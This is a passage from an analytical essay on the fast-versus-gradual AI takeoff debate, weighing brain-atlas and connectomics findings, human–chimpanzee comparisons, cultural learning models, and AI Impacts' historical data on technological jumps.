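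These counts make the deep structures look more varied than a measure of how much the types differ would. Yao and colleagues found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have many closely related types, while the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum have fewer types that differ more from one another.

Within the cortex, the atlases partly support Mountcastle's view. Siletti and her colleagues found that most kinds of inhibitory neuron occur in every area they sampled. Excitatory neurons varied more, but the change between neighbouring areas was mostly gradual. Jorstad and colleagues (2023) compared eight areas of the human cortex and found a similar ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons in all of them except the primary visual cortex, which also has excitatory types found nowhere else. Marcus and his co-authors had expected the frontal cortex to differ most from a common design. On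 this evidence the clearest exception is a sensory area, though gene activity is weak evidence of how the cells in each area connect.

### Wiring diagrams and single neurons

To map connections, researchers have to slice brain tissue very thinly, photograph it with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) describes the first complete diagram for an adult fruit fly, whose brain has roughly 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses. The researchers who labelled the diagram sorted nearly 140,000 neurons into about 8,400 types, an average of about 17 per type. A fly's brain consists largely of special-purpose parts. The chief exception is the mushroom body, where flies learn which smells to approach or avoid. It has more than 2,000 neurons of one general kind on each side, with only a few subtypes.

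No one has a complete diagram of a mammal's brain, but in 2025 a large collaboration published one for a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The main account is *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded more than 70,000 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then traced about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses in the same tissue, according to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. This cubic millimetre has about five times as many synapses as an entire fly.

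Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, compared what neurons responded to with how they were connected. They found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, both within and between layers and areas. Artificial networks that they trained on a simple task developed the same tendency, so a brain might acquire it through learning. Mountcastle's proposal and Zador's genomic bottleneck both lead us to expect compact rules like this one. But all the tissue came from visual areas, where even Marcus and his co-authors would expect the circuits to be similar.

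A brain with few kinds of neuron could still be complicated if each neuron were complicated. In 2021 David Beniaguev and two colleagues fed many patterns of input to a detailed computer simulation of a rat cortical neuron. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict when it would fire, to the nearest millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. A cortical neuron therefore does much more than a unit in an artificial network, which only adds up its inputs and applies a simple function.

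This result affects how much computing power it would take to imitate a brain, but it is weak evidence about how many principles a brain relies on. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate the neuron. Most of the difficulty therefore came from that receptor, which the brain uses again and again. Engineers might also get the same benefit by connecting several simple units, without copying the neuron.

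### A uniform learner with inborn steering

Byrnes has tried to fit the uniform cortex and the varied deep structures into one account by dividing the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with no useful knowledge and learns during the animal's life. The steering system is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains specific rules that evolved, such as those for hunger, fear and sexual behaviour, and it sends signals that train the learning system so that the animal wants some things and avoids others.

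The account predicts roughly what the atlases found. A learning system can grow by adding more copies of the same circuit, but each inborn rule may need its own cells. Byrnes had proposed the division by early 2022, before any of the atlases appeared, so he did not design it to fit them. But the prediction was fairly safe, because anatomists had long known that the hypothalamus and brainstem consist of many small, distinct clumps of cells.

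The preprint *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) uses the same division to explain the atlases. It compares adding circuits to the cortex with adding parameters to an AI model, and describes the steering system as a "reward function", AI researchers' term for the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training. Its corresponding authors, Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, also worked on Langlieb and colleagues' atlas, so they know the data well. But their agreement with Byrnes is an interpretation of the atlases, not a separate test of his account.

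The boundary between the systems is less clear than the account suggests. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning system, but Yao and colleagues found that neurons in some parts of it closely resemble those at the front of the hypothalamus. The preprint also moves the pallidum into the steering system. Smell is another problem, which Byrnes describes in *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*. Animals have inborn reactions to some smells, such as those of predators. Signals from vision and hearing go directly to the brainstem, where an inborn rule can respond to them, but smell signals go mainly to areas he assigns to the learning system.

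The largest gap in the evidence is whether the cortex learns from scratch. An atlas of adult cells can show that a region repeats the same few cell types, but not that the region starts out blank. Even if the cortex consists of copies of one circuit, evolution may have adjusted the connections within each copy, which would fit Zador's view that most animal behaviour is innate. To test this, researchers would have to compare the cortex's detailed wiring before and after experience.

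Hanson warns that one simple algorithm could explain nearly all of the brain's volume and still miss most of what makes it work. The atlases fit the first half of this warning, because the bulky regions are repetitive and a small part of the brain holds much of the variety. Byrnes would reply that the missing parts mostly supply human drives and reflexes, and that an AI could be very intelligent without them. He has guessed, with low confidence, that a program describing the human hypothalamus might take a few thousand lines.

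He is probably right about many of these cells, since a machine doesn't need to regulate breathing or body temperature. But some of them affect learning. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain help signal when things have gone better than expected, and Yao and colleagues found 39 types in the main group alone, most of which also release a second signalling chemical. If an intelligent learner needs that many different training signals, its design is less simple than the uniform cortex suggests, but if one or two are enough, the other types may serve particular needs of mice.

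### What neuroscientists believe

Researchers have not agreed that the brain is simple. Plebe (2018), a cognitive scientist, reviewed the search since the 1970s for a canonical cortical circuit. It had produced several candidates, but none that most researchers accepted. Plebe thought researchers had paid too little attention to how circuits develop.

Opinion may have moved towards Byrnes's kind of compromise. Adam Marblestone, who joined Marcus in arguing against a single cortical computation in 2014, later praised Byrnes's work as "a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature" in Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*. This doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind about the cortex. In 2016 he had proposed that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of it, which is compatible with one learning algorithm or several.

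The support of two well-informed people does not show what the whole field thinks. Hanson, Yudkowsky, Byrnes and Marcus all make claims about what research has established, but none bases his case on a survey of neuroscientists. A useful survey would need narrower questions than whether the brain is simple, because a researcher could reasonably say that the cortex uses one learning rule, that the hypothalamus uses hundreds of inborn ones, and that nobody yet knows how either works.

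### Why cell types are not principles

The number of cell types depends heavily on how researchers count. Yao and colleagues sorted the same mouse cells by gene activity into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes or 5,322 types. When they sorted cells again as a test, 87% of the cells in a typical type returned to it, compared with 98% for a typical subclass. Cells can also be classified by shape and electrical behaviour, which may group them differently. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) combines both with gene activity.

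Differences in method mostly explain why published counts give a fly's brain more cell types (about 8,400) than a mouse's (5,322) or a human's (3,313). The fly researchers traced every neuron and classified them by shape and connections. The human atlas sampled about one cell in 50,000, and Siletti and her colleagues thought they had probably missed rare types in the brainstem. Even if the counts were perfect, a brain with more types would not necessarily be more intelligent, nor would its intelligence necessarily rest on more principles.

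One principle can require many types of cell. A circuit that learns by comparing what it predicted with what happened might need some neurons to carry the prediction, others to carry the error, and several kinds of inhibitory neuron to keep their activity stable, even though a programmer could write the same rule in a few lines. Cells may also differ because they must survive in different places or because they developed from different parts of the embryo. In both human and mouse brains, the broad groups of neurons largely correspond to the parts of the embryo they came from.

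A single type of cell can also take part in many different computations. A computer's memory consists of billions of nearly identical circuits, yet the programs stored in it can have thousands of distinct parts. Cataloguing only the circuits would not reveal those parts. If evolution gave different areas of the cortex different connections between the same types of cell, an atlas based on gene activity would miss most of the difference.

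The evidence counts somewhat against Hanson's picture of a brain made of many differently structured modules, at least for the cortex. An auditory area is more likely to be able to learn to process visual input if areas share a learning method than if each has its own. The evidence counts much less against Marcus, who allowed for similar circuits in sensory areas, and hardly at all against Christiano, whose argument also works for simple minds.

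Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't require a completely uniform cortex. *Frequently Asked Questions*, by Marcus and his co-authors, includes a preliminary list of elementary computations that the cortex might perform, such as working memory, decision-making and the sequencing of events. The list has ten entries, which happens to match Yudkowsky's guess at the number of missing insights. Engineers might need many insights to build any one of these computations, but a person could reject the idea of a single cortical algorithm and still think that intelligence rests on a short list of principles.

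## What separates human brains from those of other primates

An atlas describes the human brain, but not how much evolution had to change to produce it. To estimate that, both sides compare people with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts, but they have no technology comparable to the spacecraft that took people to the Moon. This difference arose after the two lineages separated about six million years ago, or roughly 240,000 generations of 25 years. Yet where researchers can line up the two genomes, only about 1.2% of the bases differ, although other stretches are missing, duplicated or rearranged.

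Yudkowsky thinks a small change in brain design produced a huge gain, while Hanson thinks our ancestors crossed a threshold that let them accumulate culture. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that a human without culture "isn't really much better" than a chimpanzee. To copy a skill, someone has to watch closely, match another person's movements to their own, and control their hands or mouth precisely. Chimpanzees can do some of this, so Hanson thinks modest improvements were enough to cross the threshold.

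Yudkowsky and Hanson both accept that a modest biological change had enormous consequences, but they disagree about how. Yudkowsky thinks each brain became much better at thinking, and that a better-designed AI might improve in the same way. Hanson thinks each brain improved a little, and that most of the gain came from many people adding to what others knew.

### Bigger brains or better algorithms

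The human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that size explains little of the difference in intelligence. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if our ancestors had needed only bigger brains, they would probably have become human much sooner. He concluded that most of the improvement was in the brain's algorithms.

Yudkowsky also thought these algorithms had made larger brains more worthwhile. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, selection would keep the energy saving and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. He compared this to how people may spend more in total on lighting when it becomes cheaper, because they use so much more of it. He admitted that the argument doesn't show how large the returns on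 larger brains were.

It also assumes that better algorithms caused the growth. Better food could have had the same effect.

### Counting neurons

Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Her laboratory counts neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counting a sample. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another rodent's is about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also bigger. Among primates, the same increase in neurons makes the brain only about 11 times as heavy. She worked out the primate pattern without using human data, then used it to predict how many neurons a 1.5-kilogram primate brain should contain.

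| Part of the brain | Neurons predicted | Neurons found in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Cortex | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The human brain has close to the total number of neurons predicted for a primate brain of its size, but its cortex has 36% fewer than predicted. That gap may not mean much, because the counts vary widely. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, gives a range of 61 to 99 billion for the whole brain. The data are too imprecise to confirm the prediction exactly, but they make it very unlikely that humans have several times as many neurons as predicted.

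The extra neurons don't seem to have gone mainly to the prefrontal cortex. Mariana Gabi and her colleagues found no increase in its share of neurons, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). In 2018, Chad Donahue and his colleagues measured volume instead and found that the prefrontal cortex's share of the cortex's grey matter is about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, a modest difference.

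In her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel gives 28 billion neurons for the chimpanzee, a figure also predicted from the primate pattern. If it is right, humans have about three times as many. She suggested that the number of neurons in the human brain might by itself account for our abilities, and predicted that no other animal had as many. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) then reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant. All but about 6 billion are in its cerebellum, so humans still have far more in the cortex. But Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in the same year that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human figure. They used a different counting method, so the comparison is uncertain.

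Fossil skulls also suggest that farming and cities required more than a large number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel's chapter gives estimates of 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its close relatives, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. The last range overlaps with that of people today, yet Neanderthals never farmed or built cities, and our own species did neither for most of its roughly 300,000 years. This long delay is easier to explain if knowledge had to accumulate first than if a better brain was enough by itself.

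The chapter also suggests how better food could have made larger brains possible. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so modern humans, with 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain, need an extra 360 kilocalories a day. Apes already spend much of the day feeding and might not have time to find that much more. Cooked food is quicker to eat and provides more energy. Cooking could therefore have supplied the energy for a larger brain without any improvement in the brain's algorithms, which weakens Yudkowsky's inference from brain growth.

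Herculano-Houzel allows that ability may rise faster than the number of neurons and may even cross a threshold. If so, tripling brain size could produce a jump without a new architecture. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time AI reached any given level. They would get a jump this way only if they suddenly became able to use much more.

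### Genes, cells and connections

Several genes found only in humans seem to increase the number of neurons. One, ARHGAP11B, began as an incomplete copy of an older gene after our lineage split from the chimpanzee's. When researchers in Wieland Huttner's laboratory put it into mouse embryos, the stem cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied, and the normally smooth cortex sometimes folded. In 2020 his group and colleagues in Japan reported that marmoset fetuses with the gene grew a larger cortex. The NOTCH2NL genes, which two teams described in 2018, keep stem cells dividing for longer before they become neurons.

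Changes in DNA that controls other genes can have a similar effect. Some stretches stayed almost the same in other mammals but changed quickly in humans. In 2025 Debra Silver's laboratory put the human version of one of them, HARE5, into mice, and their brains grew about 6.5% larger. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size mainly to a few regulators that keep the fast growth of the fetal brain going into infancy. It notes that the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, grew more than other parts. A more speculative proposal, *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage*, attributes much of the brain expansion in monkeys, apes and humans to extra copies of one short sequence.

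At least one human-specific gene, SRGAP2C, affects connections between neurons. It makes synapses mature more slowly and lets neurons form more of them. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and their colleagues reported that mice with the gene had more connections between areas of the cortex and were better at learning to tell sensations apart. This comes closer to supporting Yudkowsky's account, because a small genetic change improved learning without adding a new part to the brain. But the effect in mice was small compared with the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

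The list of known genes may be misleading. Brain size is easy to measure, so a gene that enlarges the brain would be easier to recognise than one that changes how neurons learn.

Comparisons of cell types have found few differences between humans and other primates. Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues (2023) compared one area of the cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. The great apes, including humans, had nearly the same cell types, and only a few hundred genes showed a pattern of activity unique to humans. In the prefrontal cortex, Shaojie Ma and colleagues (2022) found 109 cell types that were shared by humans, chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets, and five that were not. One of the five, a type of immune cell, was found only in humans.

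Von Economo neurons are a weaker candidate for a special cell than they once seemed, because researchers have since found them in whales and elephants. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, a 2005 article, describes these large spindle-shaped cells as unique to apes and humans and much more numerous in humans.

Long-distance connections differ more clearly. The arcuate fasciculus is a bundle of fibres that links language areas at the front and side of the human brain. In 2008 James Rilling and his colleagues found that the branch running into the lower part of the temporal lobe was much weaker or absent in chimpanzees. In 2025 Yannick Becker, Angela Friederici and their colleagues reported that scans of brains from wild and captive chimpanzees showed this connection, though it was weaker than in humans. The human branch now appears to be a strengthened form of an older connection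 rather than a new one.

Sahil Loomba and his colleagues (2022) compared the wiring between individual neurons in mice, macaques and humans at the level of synapses, which brain scans can't show. They found that inhibitory neurons connect to one another far more in human cortex than in mouse cortex. The comparison didn't include chimpanzees, so it can't show whether any of this change happened after the human lineage split from theirs.

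### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Nobody can raise a child without culture to test Hanson's claim about individuals, so small children are the nearest substitute. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. *The lemur baseline*, a later study that used the same battery, lists ten physical tasks and six social ones. The physical tasks included remembering where a reward was, comparing quantities and using a tool. In the social tasks, a person showed how to solve a problem, pointed to a cup or looked in a particular direction.

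The children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical tasks right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. If the children were more intelligent in general, they should have outscored the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from others, which develop early and give them access to what their group knows.

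The equal scores on physical tasks are unsurprising given the children's age. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes *Science* as saying that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The experiment therefore shows that children surpass apes in social skills first, but not that their physical reasoning stays at the level of apes. In 2014 Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and their colleagues reported that children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks at age two, but children were ahead by four. Their lead on social tasks also grew. The later physical advantage could come from better brains or from two more years of learning from adults.

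Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the children dealt with their own species while the apes had to understand a human. This difference could exaggerate the gap in social scores, but it wouldn't explain why the physical scores were equal.

The battery's tasks may also be too easy to reveal some important differences. In the 2012 study *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, baboons and macaques did about as well as apes on most tasks, despite having much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported similar results for ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams. If ravens can score about as well as chimpanzees, a toddler's similar score is weak evidence that human and chimpanzee brains are equally good at physical reasoning.

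### How knowledge accumulates

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people survive in most places only because they learn from those who already live there. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers ate nardoo, a plant the Yandruwandha also ate, but did not know how to prepare it safely. In the 1820s an epidemic in Greenland killed many of the Polar Inuit's most experienced people. The survivors could not make kayaks or bows until visitors from another group taught them about 40 years later.

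Henrich had already published a model, in 2004, that shows how a threshold might arise. Suppose *N* learners all copy the most skilled person in their group. A typical learner falls short of the model by an amount *α*, but the results vary by an amount *β*, so someone may do better. The best skill in the group then changes in each generation, on average, by

change = −*α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.577)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from taking the best of *N* attempts. With 1,000 learners, the gain is about 7.5*β*. If the typical loss is 8*β*, the group's skill falls by 0.5*β* a generation. If copying improves by an eighth, so that the loss is 7*β*, skill rises by 0.5*β* a generation. A small improvement in each brain can therefore turn steady decline into steady growth, which is the kind of threshold Hanson has in mind.

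The historical evidence for the model is weaker than its logic. Henrich used it to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost bone tools and fitted clothing after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. Krist Vaesen and his colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain this or other changes in prehistoric technology.

Chimpanzees also have some of the ability to learn from others that Hanson thinks made the difference. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues gave 66 of them a box that released peanuts if they fetched a ball, held open a drawer and put the ball inside. None worked it out in three months. After the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill from them. This suggests that humans passed the threshold by improving an existing ability, although it doesn't show that chimpanzees could keep building on what they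 learn over generations.

The best argument that culture isn't the whole explanation comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2013 that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He thought technology needed both individual intelligence and a way to pass on knowledge. If so, there may be no sensible way to say what share of human success comes from each, just as nobody can say what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

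Yudkowsky also considered whether sharing knowledge was a gain that could happen only once. AI starts with human knowledge, so it might not get the same benefit. He answered that humans may be only barely able to share knowledge, since they teach slowly and badly, while AIs could copy whole skills exactly. But he acknowledged that going from no sharing to 1% might bring a larger gain than going from 1% to 99%. He takes the printing press as a sign that later improvements can still matter a great deal.

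In their 2021 discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would meet a similar threshold. Yudkowsky expected the history of AI to be complicated too, with strange thresholds of its own. Ngo replied that human progress was abrupt because our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn from. AI can learn from people, who can also do whatever it can't yet do. This is a good reason to expect culture to make AI development more gradual, at least for systems that learn from people or work with them. Byrnes's brain-like AI, which would learn mostly from scratch, might benefit less.

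### What selection favoured

Christiano's main objection in *Takeoff speeds* is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture, so there may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at these things. He added that selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to later generations, even if the group gains enormously. AI developers, by contrast, look for useful abilities from the start.

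AI Impacts makes the same objection and argues that if selection had favoured humanlike success all along, there would probably have been creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like people but somewhat worse at everything. Engineers who want humanlike ability should therefore produce such intermediate systems first. AI Impacts also doubts that humans are disproportionately better at getting by physically and socially in the short term, which is what evolution did favour.

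One reply is that selection favoured intelligence for much of human prehistory, as Yudkowsky believes. But this doesn't answer the point about science, because an ability that improves steadily can suddenly become useful for something else. A better reply is the breadth of human ability, which Yudkowsky and Byrnes stress. Christiano explains why chimpanzees are bad at programming, but not why humans became good at so many things that evolution never favoured. That breadth is some evidence for a general method of learning.

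AI developers do not aim directly at every ability they want, either, since language models pick up many abilities while learning to predict text. Christiano accepted that a single system's training can shift suddenly towards a newly useful skill, but he did not expect the whole field to change direction that way. I think his objection is a strong reason not to infer the speed of AI progress from the speed of human evolution, but it is weaker against the claim that one method can work across many fields.

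### Whether Hanson's condition has been met

Researchers have not found the large architectural difference that Hanson said would make him reconsider. The arcuate fasciculus is probably the best candidate, but it is a stronger connection between existing areas, not the extra structure for abstract thought that he described. On the evidence available in late 2026, he was right to call the two architectures much the same.

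This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view than it might seem. He expected human brains to have better algorithms, and an algorithm can improve without a new region or cell type. For example, a slight change in how synapses strengthen might affect the whole cortex without changing its layout. Hanson himself told AI Impacts that "even small parts can be potent".

The finding that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain also fits Byrnes's view, which Hanson rejects, that the cortex uses one general learning method. If Byrnes is right, evolution could have made humans more intelligent largely by adding more cortex. Hanson and Byrnes would both expect this finding, for different reasons, so the likelihood ratio between gradual progress and fast takeoff stays close to 1. Comparing human and chimpanzee cortex synapse by synapse, before and after learning, would be more informative because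 it could show whether the two species learn by different rules.

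## How often technologies jump ahead of their trend

Comparing brains does little to help us decide between the two views, so it matters a lot how common sudden jumps are in technology generally. If they are rare, we would need strong evidence to think fast takeoff probable. AI Impacts has tried to measure how common they are by collecting historical trends, and Hanson has tried looking at how unevenly scientists cite one another's papers.

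### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts started with about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trend. Its sources included questions on Facebook and Quora, responses to a bounty, and a Google Images search for abrupt graphs. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts then looked for measures with usable historical data, leaving out those that nobody cares about. It had yet to finish investigating around 50 of the suggestions.

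They went through each trend one record at a time, judging the earlier trend afresh before each new record. They took the average rate of progress over the period they had chosen and calculated

size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last record

In their example, a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years it took gives a jump of 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress does not count as a jump.

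Some trends were so short or irregular that almost any new record would have looked surprising. The researchers therefore called a jump "robust" only if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in April 2020, gives these totals for 38 trends in about 21 areas:

| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Robust, over 100 years |
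|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

There are fewer events than jumps because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The ten events in the last column are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor.

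Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". This somewhat weakens AI Impacts' earlier dismissals of several arguments for a jump in AI, which it had made partly because it thought jumps in technology were extremely rare. It had verified only about five examples at the time.

### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

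The clearest jump was in the energy that explosives release for their weight. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. In 1945 nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If the earlier trend was exponential, power had doubled about every 500 years, so the jump took about 11 doublings, or 5,600 years of progress, at once. AI Impacts' fuller data gave about 7,000 years. If the trend was a straight line, the same jump equaled about 3 million years of progress, so the size of even the clearest jump depends heavily on the choice of curve.

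Grace listed several possible reasons for the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. By the time anyone understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material. Yet nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion than conventional ones, so someone who tracked only cost might have seen no jump.

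Penicillin is a famous invention, but it did not cause a jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing American syphilis cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. Penicillin also doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the drug it replaced, provided patients took the older drug. But it was much less unpleasant, so more people probably completed their treatment.

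AI Impacts therefore also looked at the total burden of treatment on the patient, including the suffering it caused. This burden was already falling very quickly. Not long before, doctors had been giving patients mercury, and some had deliberately infected them with malaria. The older drug was terrible to take, but people had nicknamed it the "magic bullet" because it was the first treatment that really worked. The researchers found no clear jump on this measure either, though they had no good figures for it. They did not investigate the many other infections that penicillin treats.

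### What the jumps had in common

Jumps were most common in product features, such as a ship's size, that are not the product's main purpose. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could shoot 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. In both cases, people may have had the means to set the record earlier but no good reason to.

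None of the three trends that came closest to measuring overall value contained a jump. We would expect this if jumps are rarer on measures that people try hard to improve, a possibility Grace left for future work. But three trends are a very small sample, and they were hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

Several jumps happened when a fast-improving technology crossed a threshold that had kept it out of the competition. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. It would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic, but it couldn't fly nearly that far. By the time an aeroplane first crossed nonstop, in 1919, aeroplanes had improved enough that it flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

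This case partly supports both sides of the takeoff dispute. As Christiano would expect, slightly worse aeroplanes had existed for years, and anyone following their speed and range could have predicted the jump. But someone who followed only the record for crossing the ocean would have had no warning, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects. Similarly, AI could improve steadily but seem to become capable of a job suddenly, when it gained the one ability it had lacked.

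Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace made the count quickly and thought someone should check it, but if the pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

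A technology can jump far ahead of trend on one measure and still be nearly useless. The first transatlantic telegraph was more than 2,000 years ahead of trend in how fast it could send a short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. For anything longer than about 1,400 words, a ship was faster. The AI Impacts post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the first version of an important new device is nearly always poor in this way, because its inventors concentrate on making it work at all. It names the atomic bomb as the clearest exception. Fissile material was so scarce, and the war so urgent, that the first bombs had to be usable weapons.

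This pattern favours the gradual view if a poor first version of powerful AI gives people time to respond. They might not get much time, since progress usually speeds up after a breakthrough, according to the same post. Within ten years of the first atomic bombs, for example, the United States had fitted a weapon of similar power into an artillery shell.

### Hanson's evidence for small steps

In a 2018 post, Hanson (*How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*) suggested using citations to test whether recent AI progress is unusually lumpy. Important papers get more citations, so a field that advances in a few big steps should have a more unequal distribution of citations. He expected citations of recent machine-learning papers to be distributed much as in other fields, but said a much more unequal distribution could change his mind. He did not report running the test.

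He relied on an article in *Science*, which said that citations follow the same distribution in most disciplines after an adjustment for each discipline's average. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) had reported this result in *Universality of citation distributions*. The chance that a paper gets, say, 50 citations varies a great deal between disciplines, but if each paper's citations are divided by its discipline's average, every discipline they studied follows the same curve.

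A larger check, *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011), found that many fields, but not all, have similar citation distributions. So Hanson went too far when he told AI Impacts in 2019 that the pattern does not depend on the field.

Hanson also told AI Impacts that the most cited papers get a fairly small share of all citations. This is separate from the claim that every field has the same distribution, since that distribution could still be very unequal. The *Science* article fitted the data with a lognormal curve, on which the logarithm of the number of citations follows a bell curve. If, for illustration, about one paper in six got at least three times as many citations as the median paper, then on a lognormal curve the top 1% of papers would get about 11% of all citations and the top 10% about 43%. Most citations would still go to papers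 outside the top 10%, as Hanson says, but a small minority of papers would get a large share.

Hanson also noticed, soon after publishing the post, that researchers might cite papers based on their rank within their field. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations however large an advance it was, and every field would look equally lumpy. He thought this would be surprising, but suggested that data on patent values might be more relevant.

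He also claimed that, according to the literature on innovation, most innovation consists of many small steps. In the 2019 interview he named no study, but he recalled a graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. He added that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well, which smooths out its effect.

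AI Impacts' figures support this claim better than the locomotives do. Large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the progress in its trends, even though the researchers had gone looking for jumps. In trends with at least one such jump, the figure was 38%. So most progress did not come from large jumps, as Hanson says, but a single jump could still account for much of a technology's progress.

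### From these rates to AI

The same survey gives very different starting estimates for AI, depending on which figure one uses. About 32% of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point. The average rate of such jumps was about 0.1% a year, or 2% over 20 years, but a yearly rate is a poor guide to a field that moves as fast as AI. The share of progress that came from jumps, 14%, is probably more useful for estimating how likely AI is to pass the human level during a jump.

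All these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the trends were ones people had suggested as possible jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, tries to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust jump. That would be 4 out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded up to about 10%.

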